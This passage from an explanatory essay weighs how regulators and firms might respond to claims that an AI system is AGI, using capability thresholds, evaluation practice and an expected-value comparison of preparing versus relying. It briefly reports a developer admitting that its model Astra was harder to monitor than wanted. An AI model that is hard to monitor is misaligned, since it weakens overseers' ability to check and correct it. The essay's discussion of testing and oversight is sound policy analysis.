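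Delay costs the company money, which makes its claim more believable, but calling a product dangerously capable also advertises it. OpenAI also judged its own model. Constantin reports that the American government's review before release is voluntary and does not amount to approval, while the European Commission can begin its own evaluations only once a model is on the market.

For a regulator, a threshold like this is still much more useful than a finding that a system is AGI. An agency could keep a private set of recently discovered software flaws, give the model a fixed amount of time and computing power, and see how many it exploits. The law could then require specific actions depending on the result. A law that applied to "AGI" would lead to years of litigation over what the term means.

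Thresholds measure what a model can do, but a regulator also needs to know what it tends to do. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than it would like, and no test of hacking ability would reveal that. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Generality matters here because a system that attempts almost any task needs checking for far more dangers than a chess program. A regulator can use a measure of the system's range to decide how widely to test, without ruling on whether it is AGI.

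### The costs of believing and of dismissing

Collins blames hype for the field's repeated "winters", which are one harm caused by false announcements. Such announcements also lead people to pay for machines they end up not using, as the MD Anderson Cancer Center did with Watson, and make people more likely to ignore the next announcement, even if it is true.

Dismissing a true announcement could do more harm. Governments would be late to test the system, and workers and schools would be late to adapt. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that, on the day Huang announced AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentioned that OpenAI had abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Someone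 who had stopped paying attention because the AGI claim was badly supported might have missed both warnings, which apply whether or not Astra is AGI.

People can avoid much of this by separating two decisions, whether to prepare for a general machine and whether to rely on one. If being unprepared for a general machine would cost twenty times as much as preparing, then preparing is worthwhile when the chance that the claim is true exceeds 1 in 20. But suppose replacing a department with the machine would save a firm $1 million if the claim is true and lose it $5 million if the claim is false. The firm gains on average only if *p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 5, where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, so *p* must be above about 83%. A firm that puts the chance at 39% should prepare for the machine and keep the department.

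If people prepare whenever a claim has a 1-in-20 chance of being true, about nineteen preparations in twenty will turn out to be unnecessary, and people may not bother to prepare when it matters. Early steps should therefore be cheap and useful even if the claim is false. Testing new models for dangerous abilities is a good example, since a system can be dangerous without being general.
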